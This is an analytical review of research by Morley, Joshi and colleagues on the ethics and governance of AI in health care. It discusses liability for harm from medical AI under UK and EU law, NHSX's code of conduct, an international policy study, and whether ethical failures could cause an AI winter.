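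The preprint's third step, that transparent allocation of responsibility becomes "almost impossible", is too strong. Investigators can often find a fault without understanding the algorithm. They can test a heart-rate monitor on people with different skin colours, or check whether errors began after an update. Contracts and software records can show who did what, if the companies have to disclose them. Tracing a fault may still be slow and expensive, and an injured patient can rarely pay for it.

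The authors illustrate the fourth step with a hypothetical heart-rate monitor that gives its user a "heart health score". The user starts to track their activity, compares their diet with the recommended one and takes up exercise. If they develop heart failure anyway, others may see them as a "bad user" who ignored objective advice and does not deserve publicly funded care. But the device may have been faulty, or its software or training data may have been poor.

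Because heart-rate monitors are less accurate on darker skin, people of colour could get worse advice and then more of the blame. A health system might then predict that they have worse hearts, and insurers could use that prediction against them. Joshi and her co-authors also object to blaming patients who ignore good advice, because many unhealthy habits have social causes and a score does not give anyone the money or time to change them.

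Now suppose that the monitor sends its data to a doctor, whose advice then harms the patient. Several parties could be at fault:

- The doctor may have accepted a reading that they should have questioned, though they may have had no means of checking it.
- The hospital may have had no policy that let doctors overrule the algorithm.
- The manufacturer may have written poor code or used poor data.
- The regulator may have approved the device without assessing it properly.

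A buyer or retailer may also have skipped its own checks because it relied on the regulator's. Morley and colleagues want "distributed responsibility", in which everyone in this chain answers for their part. The grid barely develops the idea. Two of its traceability cells, the interpersonal and sectoral ones, are where the doctor and the manufacturer would belong, but they only refer readers to the institutional cell, which is mostly about unclear liability slowing adoption.

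### Negligence and product liability

One objection is that negligence law already answers the question. The preprint reports the legal scholar Daniel Schönberger's view that a doctor who met the duty of care is not negligent merely because an algorithm was wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded more broadly that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

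The law gives fairly definite starting points for the monitor. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the Bolam test still applies. Under that test, doctors are generally not negligent if they act as a responsible body of their colleagues would. NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust cannot escape a claim just by blaming its supplier.

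The developer of a medical application may also owe the patient a duty. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a program that misreads scans. The developer may be liable if they should have known that the program's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

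A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's mistake. If there are several wrongdoers and that test is impractical, a court can sometimes ask whether each party made a "material contribution". The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce sees no reason to exclude AI from this approach.

These rules weaken the claim that nobody knows where liability lies, but a patient still has to show that somebody was careless, even when relying on material contribution. If the doctor acted reasonably and the fault stays hidden in the software, a negligence claim may fail.

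The standard of care is also uncertain. The taskforce's statement is not law, although English judges have adopted earlier ones. According to Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*, doctors, trusts and manufacturers do not yet know what courts will expect because there are no decided cases on medical AI. Doctors could face claims both for following bad advice and for failing to use a good tool, a risk Schönberger foresaw. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, has warned that doctors and the NHS could be blamed for systems they did not build, eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports. This supports the fourth step of the traceability argument, but it is a warning and not yet a record of court decisions.

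Distributed responsibility might not help the patient much in practice. A patient who had to pursue five organisations for a fifth of the compensation each would be worse off than one who could claim it all from the hospital. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the others, which would be fairer than making the patient work out the shares.

The claimant could also bring a product liability claim, which requires proof that a defective product caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs these claims. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products, so the monitor would qualify more easily than a heart-health app that the patient had downloaded. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

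In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* sets out proposals to cover software and AI however the customer receives them. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise. This would directly address the third step of the argument, because the producer would bear the risk that nobody could find the fault. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

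The European Union is further ahead. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so patients harmed by older tools will still rely on the old rules. The law firm CMS says the directive provides for the disclosure of documents and lets courts presume a defect in some circumstances. The EU has no separate law on fault. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the EU's AI Act does not cover private claims, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability.

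## The governance proposals and how the work was received

Joshi and her co-authors wrote more about what governments and health services should do before patients come to harm than about liability law, which mostly applies afterwards. Their proposals are in the 2020 review, an article on English policy and a study of ten countries and territories.

### Eleven considerations for policymakers

Morley and colleagues end the preprint with eleven considerations for policymakers and link each to the relevant cells of the grid. The table shows the number of these links, out of a possible six for each kind of concern.

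| Consideration | Epistemic | Normative | Traceability | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that health workers need | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Which tasks to give to AI | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Evidence that a product works | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Reporting harm and seeking redress | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Including everyone with a stake | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Explaining specific decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
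| Reliability, replicability and safety | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Openness about how AI fits into clinical work | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Using and protecting health data | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| How AI challenges the principles of bioethics | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency at scale | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Explaining specific decisions, for example, is linked to seven cells. Two are epistemic concerns, misdiagnosis of one patient and misdiagnosis at scale. Three are normative concerns, an individual's loss of autonomy, discrimination against groups, and the concentration of new tools in private companies. The last two concern traceability, and they are a patient being blamed as a "bad user" and unclear liability that may stop a hospital from adopting a tool. Most of these links make sense. A doctor who can see that a program relied on the wrong blood test may catch a misdiagnosis,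 and it is harder to blame a patient who can show that the program was at fault.

The authors do not explain the links, though, and some are puzzling. Explaining decisions has no link to the interpersonal level, where a doctor has to discuss a recommendation with a patient. Including everyone with a stake has no normative link, although the authors argue elsewhere in the preprint that public involvement could keep a health system from adopting values that society does not share.

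The links are also too numerous to help much with setting priorities. On average, each consideration is linked to about ten of the 18 cells. A policymaker worried about misdiagnosis at scale would find that ten of the eleven considerations apply.

Several considerations cover topics that the authors had excluded from the review, such as evidence of efficacy, data privacy and patient involvement. Policymakers need to think about these topics, but including them makes it harder to tell which recommendations are specific to AI.

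Joshi and her co-authors also suggest certifying professionals who want to use AI tools. They doubt that technical fixes for biased or poor data will have much effect soon, because developers have little reason to adopt them unless doing so brings a commercial advantage or the law requires it. They point out that most of the new rules cover medical products but not the wellness industry, whose apps and devices people can buy without seeing a doctor.

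### Proportionate governance and the code of conduct

Proportionate governance means matching the strictness of the rules to the risk. Morley and Joshi explained how NHSX planned to do this in an article for Eurohealth's *Digital Health Systems* (2019). The lighter part of the plan was a code of conduct for developers, with ten points:

1. Understand the users, their needs and the setting.
2. Define the outcome and how the technology will contribute to it.
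3. Use data in line with the guidelines for the purpose.
4. Be fair, open and accountable about which data the product uses.
5. Use open standards.
6. Be open about the limitations of the data.
7. Show what type of algorithm it is, how its performance will be validated and how it will fit into care.
8. Produce evidence that the product works and is worth the money.
9. Build security into the design.
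10. Define the commercial strategy.

NHSX drew up the code with a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views between rounds. It published a first draft in September 2018 with a questionnaire for the public, and a revised version in February 2019 after meetings with companies, academics, regulators and patient groups. Most of the points restated existing law or NHS guidance, and only points 7, 8 and 10 were new.

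NICE's evidence standards set out point 8 in detail for developers. NHSX was still writing a how-to guide for point 7, and it had turned the whole code into a self-assessment workbook for companies. Morley and Joshi thought this practical help was needed because principles are "necessary but not sufficient" for responsible AI.

Morley and Joshi also thought the code would not protect patients well enough from riskier systems, which would need "harder governance mechanisms". They did not say what these mechanisms would be or how risky a system had to be to need them. NHSX was still surveying developers, interviewing hospital staff and looking for gaps in the law with the regulators. Morley and Joshi acknowledged this and said they were not claiming to have solved the problem. The report they edited for NHSX followed three months later.

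Proportionality is sensible, but it depends on somebody judging the risk correctly in advance. A symptom chatbot could lead someone having a heart attack to stay at home, even though it might look like a low-risk source of information.

### The study of ten countries and territories

A national code has limited power over a product developed in several countries. In the 2022 study, Morley and colleagues looked at where governments could cooperate. The Global Digital Health Partnership, whose members are 30 countries and territories plus the World Health Organization, commissioned the work.

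The researchers began with a quick review of the literature, in which they looked at 260 abstracts and included 32 papers. They also read policy documents from eight countries. They approached 16 members of the partnership and interviewed senior policymakers from ten: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Uruguay and Wales. Two researchers coded each interview separately and discussed any differences. Finally, they invited ten people to a focus group to test their ideas, and six came.

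They found four areas where cooperation would help:

- **Leadership and oversight.** Participants wanted governments to say which health problems AI should address, and an international body to help countries put policies into practice.
- **A whole-system approach.** Many countries had separate policies for data, AI and simpler products such as apps. Participants wanted consistent rules from the collection of data to the use of the finished product.
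- **Standards and regulation.** Participants wanted new rules only where existing medical device law could not cope. The authors describe one such change in the United States and Japan, where a developer can ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes to an algorithm along with the product itself.
- **Engagement with the public and others.** Canada's interviewee said that consultations tend to attract "the loudest voices". Some other countries were indifferent to public engagement or did not make it a priority.

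The authors also warn about "ethics shopping", in which a company does each stage of its work wherever the rules are most convenient. It might train a program on data from patients in a poorer country with weak data protection, then sell the product in a richer one with strict rules. The patients in the first country would bear the risks and might never get the benefits. This is plausible, and the authors say something similar has happened with other medical products. But the warning comes from their introduction, not the interviews, and they do not name an AI company that has done it.

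The study's authors admit that it has several weaknesses. Each pair of researchers had two days to search for literature or policy documents and three days to read them, and nobody assessed the quality of the papers. The authors interviewed people from the countries that were available, so they heard a fairly narrow range of opinion. They call the study a starting point for further research.

The two samples of countries do not match well either. According to the paper, the eight countries in the policy document sample were chosen partly because they had agreed to an interview, but India, Japan and the United States are not among the ten interviewed. One of the paper's main examples of good practice, a British database of chest scans from the pandemic, was NHSX's own project. Developers could use the scans for free if they let the NHS use the resulting models for free during the pandemic.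 The paper does not report whether any of those models helped patients.

Four years later, countries still regulate medical AI in different ways. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (Leal, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight countries and used the European Union and a few others as further examples. In the EU, an AI medical device must satisfy both the general AI law and the medical device law. In South Korea, the law on digital medical products takes priority over the general AI law where the two overlap. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on their existing regulators.

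There is more agreement about checking products after approval. Leal and colleagues report that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and China are developing ways to oversee AI that changes while in use. The 2022 participants hoped for easier access to health data across borders, but countries may be moving away from this. Governments increasingly treat national health data as a strategic asset and want to depend less on foreign platforms.

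### Would an ethical failure cause an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. Joshi and her co-authors use this danger as a practical reason for governments to act early. Put together from their papers, the argument has four steps:

1. A poorly governed AI tool harms patients or misuses their data.
2. Patients and clinicians lose trust in medical AI generally.
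3. They refuse to use it, or lawmakers respond with bad rules.
4. Investment and adoption stall, and patients lose the benefits.

In the preprint, Morley and colleagues call the third step a "double bottleneck", Floridi's term, because public rejection and bad law can each hold the technology back. They add that patients who lose trust may look for care outside the health service, where the risks could be greater.

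In Eurohealth, Morley and Joshi cite the precedent of care.data, a programme to build a national database of patients' medical records for research and more consistent care. It closed in 2016 after failing to win the trust of patients and clinicians. This is good evidence that distrust can end a project, but weaker evidence for the second step, because care.data was a database, not an AI tool, and its failure did not stop the government from announcing the NHS AI Lab three years later. The NHS also has a new national data platform, which relies more on exchanging data between institutions than on one central store.

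Trust may also depend on who uses the data. In the same issue of the journal, Gemma Williams and Nick Fahy report that the public broadly supports universities using health data for research, but is less keen on companies using it to improve their products. A scandal at a company might therefore do little harm to university research.

The comparison with earlier AI winters does not fit the argument very well. Only the 2022 study mentions them, and there Morley and colleagues attribute the winters of the 1970s and 1980s to the gap between what people expected of AI and what it could do. A tool can respect everyone's rights and still fall short of expectations, so this history is a better argument against exaggerated promises than for stronger ethical rules.

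There is little sign of an AI winter in medicine in 2026. The NHS is preparing to adopt more AI tools, as NICE's recent draft guidance shows, and the US Food and Drug Administration is bringing AI into its scientific reviews. Joshi and her co-authors had expected doctors to hold back until liability was settled, but adoption has continued without a clear answer.

Adoption does not prove trust, however, because patients rarely choose the software that reads their scans. In the 2022 study, half of the countries reported that their clinicians were apprehensive about AI. Some reasons were ethical, such as privacy, but clinicians also feared extra work and losing their jobs. None of these papers measures trust before and after a well-known failure, which would be a proper test. Early governance may also have helped to prevent an AI winter, in which case the absence of one would support the authors'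 argument. The argument is fairly convincing about individual projects but has much less support as a prediction about the whole field.

### Who has used the categories

Morley and Floridi have made the fullest use of the 2020 review. Their updated version has had more than 2,000 downloads on the research site SSRN since they posted it in October 2024. It keeps the same rows and columns, but the abstract describes two of the concerns differently:

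- Normative concerns are now about AI changing the meaning of health, the nature of health care and the practice of medicine. The abstract does not mention unfair outcomes.
- Traceability concerns now come from the "black box" nature of the whole development process, which weakens existing ways of holding people to account.

The second change is an improvement, because finding who is responsible often depends more on what each company did than on how the algorithm works. But two of the original authors reused their own framework, which does not show that other researchers find it helpful.

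*Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries* (Dut, 2026) is an independent example. Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting and preventing harm from medicines. Dut lists all six original concerns and cites the 2020 review, among other sources, for each group of them. Some of the wording is close to the preprint's, including an example of a hospital program that leads to too much or too little prescribing for unclear reasons.

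Dut adds four concerns:

- *Exclusivity* arises when dominant companies and data sources build the assumptions of one region into an algorithm. Dut's example is Western individualism in contrast to Ubuntu, an African ethic that emphasises community.
- *Cultural devaluation* means giving too little weight to community cohesion in the pursuit of individual autonomy.
- *Debased governance* means that technology companies gain power over care without the duties that doctors owe to society.
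- *Trust deficit* covers hacking and damage to the relationship between patients and doctors.

The last two are close to problems that Joshi and her co-authors had already described. Cultural devaluation also resembles their fear that a health system could become "overfitted" to one set of values. But they were thinking mainly of values within one society, while Dut is concerned with rich countries exporting their values to poor ones. Dut's concern also challenges the preprint, which treats the loss of individual autonomy as a central harm and does not address whether every society gives autonomy the same importance.

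Dut drops the six levels and puts traceability under "metaethics", an odd label because metaethics is normally the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Dut's main policy conclusion does not depend much on the categories. South Sudan's medicines regulator mostly acts on warnings from outside its own laboratories, so Dut thinks the country should invest in digital infrastructure and basic drug safety before it buys AI.

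By contrast, the 2022 study only cites the review. Morley and colleagues summarise the three concerns and the levels in one sentence of the introduction, then analyse the interviews using other themes. This may be because they were asking a different question, but it suggests the grid is more useful for listing ethical problems than for studying what governments do about them.

### Comparisons and objections

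Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021) independently reviewed much of the same field in *Artificial intelligence for good health*. They screened 12,722 records from before the autumn of 2018 and included 103. They developed their themes as they read, whereas the 2020 team started with a map, and they arrived at privacy, trust, accountability and bias. They compared these with the 2020 review and found that trust, bias and traceability (their "accountability") appear in both. This is some evidence that the 2020 categories reflect real concerns in the literature and not just the starting map, although the two teams probably read some of the same papers.

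Murphy and colleagues also note that the 2020 review excluded privacy and security, which were among their own main findings. This supports the view that the exclusions removed something important, though Murphy and colleagues do not call the decision a mistake.

They found that the literature paid little attention to public health, such as disease surveillance and prevention, and largely ignored poorer countries. Only six of the 103 publications had a main author from a low- or middle-income country. The 2020 review does better on public health, because its group and societal levels include problems such as faulty influenza forecasts. It does little to address the neglect of poorer countries. None of its six levels is international, so the grid has no obvious place for problems like ethics shopping, in which one country bears the risks and another gets the benefits.

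Murphy and colleagues add that few authors had asked the people they were worried about for their views. Ethicists were concerned that care robots deceive older people, but in one study the people in care did not share this concern and said they preferred a robot to a human carer. The 2020 review has the same limitation, since it recommends public involvement but takes its list of harms from published literature.

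Ratti, Morrison and Jakab (2025) raise a broader objection in *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They reviewed 164 articles from 2021 to 2023, along with 20 earlier reviews, and concluded that general principles are "uninformative" for people designing or using AI in a particular part of medicine. They started with a list of familiar themes, such as privacy and fairness, but had to put 114 entries in a column marked "other". Some of these were variations on the familiar themes, while others needed new categories, including deskilling, AI's environmental impact and unequal access to AI.

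Ratti and colleagues do not cite the 2020 review, so their criticism is not aimed at it in particular. They may have missed it because they searched for earlier reviews that used the word "systematic" or "scoping", and it was called a "mapping review". They mainly criticize a set of five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, justice, autonomy and explainability. The grid is more specific than these principles and already includes deskilling and the loss of human contact in care, but it does not mention environmental impact.

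The objection applies more directly to the eleven considerations. A radiology department buying a program will not learn from "reliability, replicability and safety" how many missed cancers to accept in return for fewer false alarms. Morley and Joshi had partly anticipated the objection when they said principles were not enough and began writing practical guides. Ratti and colleagues recommend more studies of AI in actual use, including reports of failed attempts to make it responsible. Only 23 of the articles in their main review were empirical, and in at least five of those, researchers asked people about hypothetical cases.
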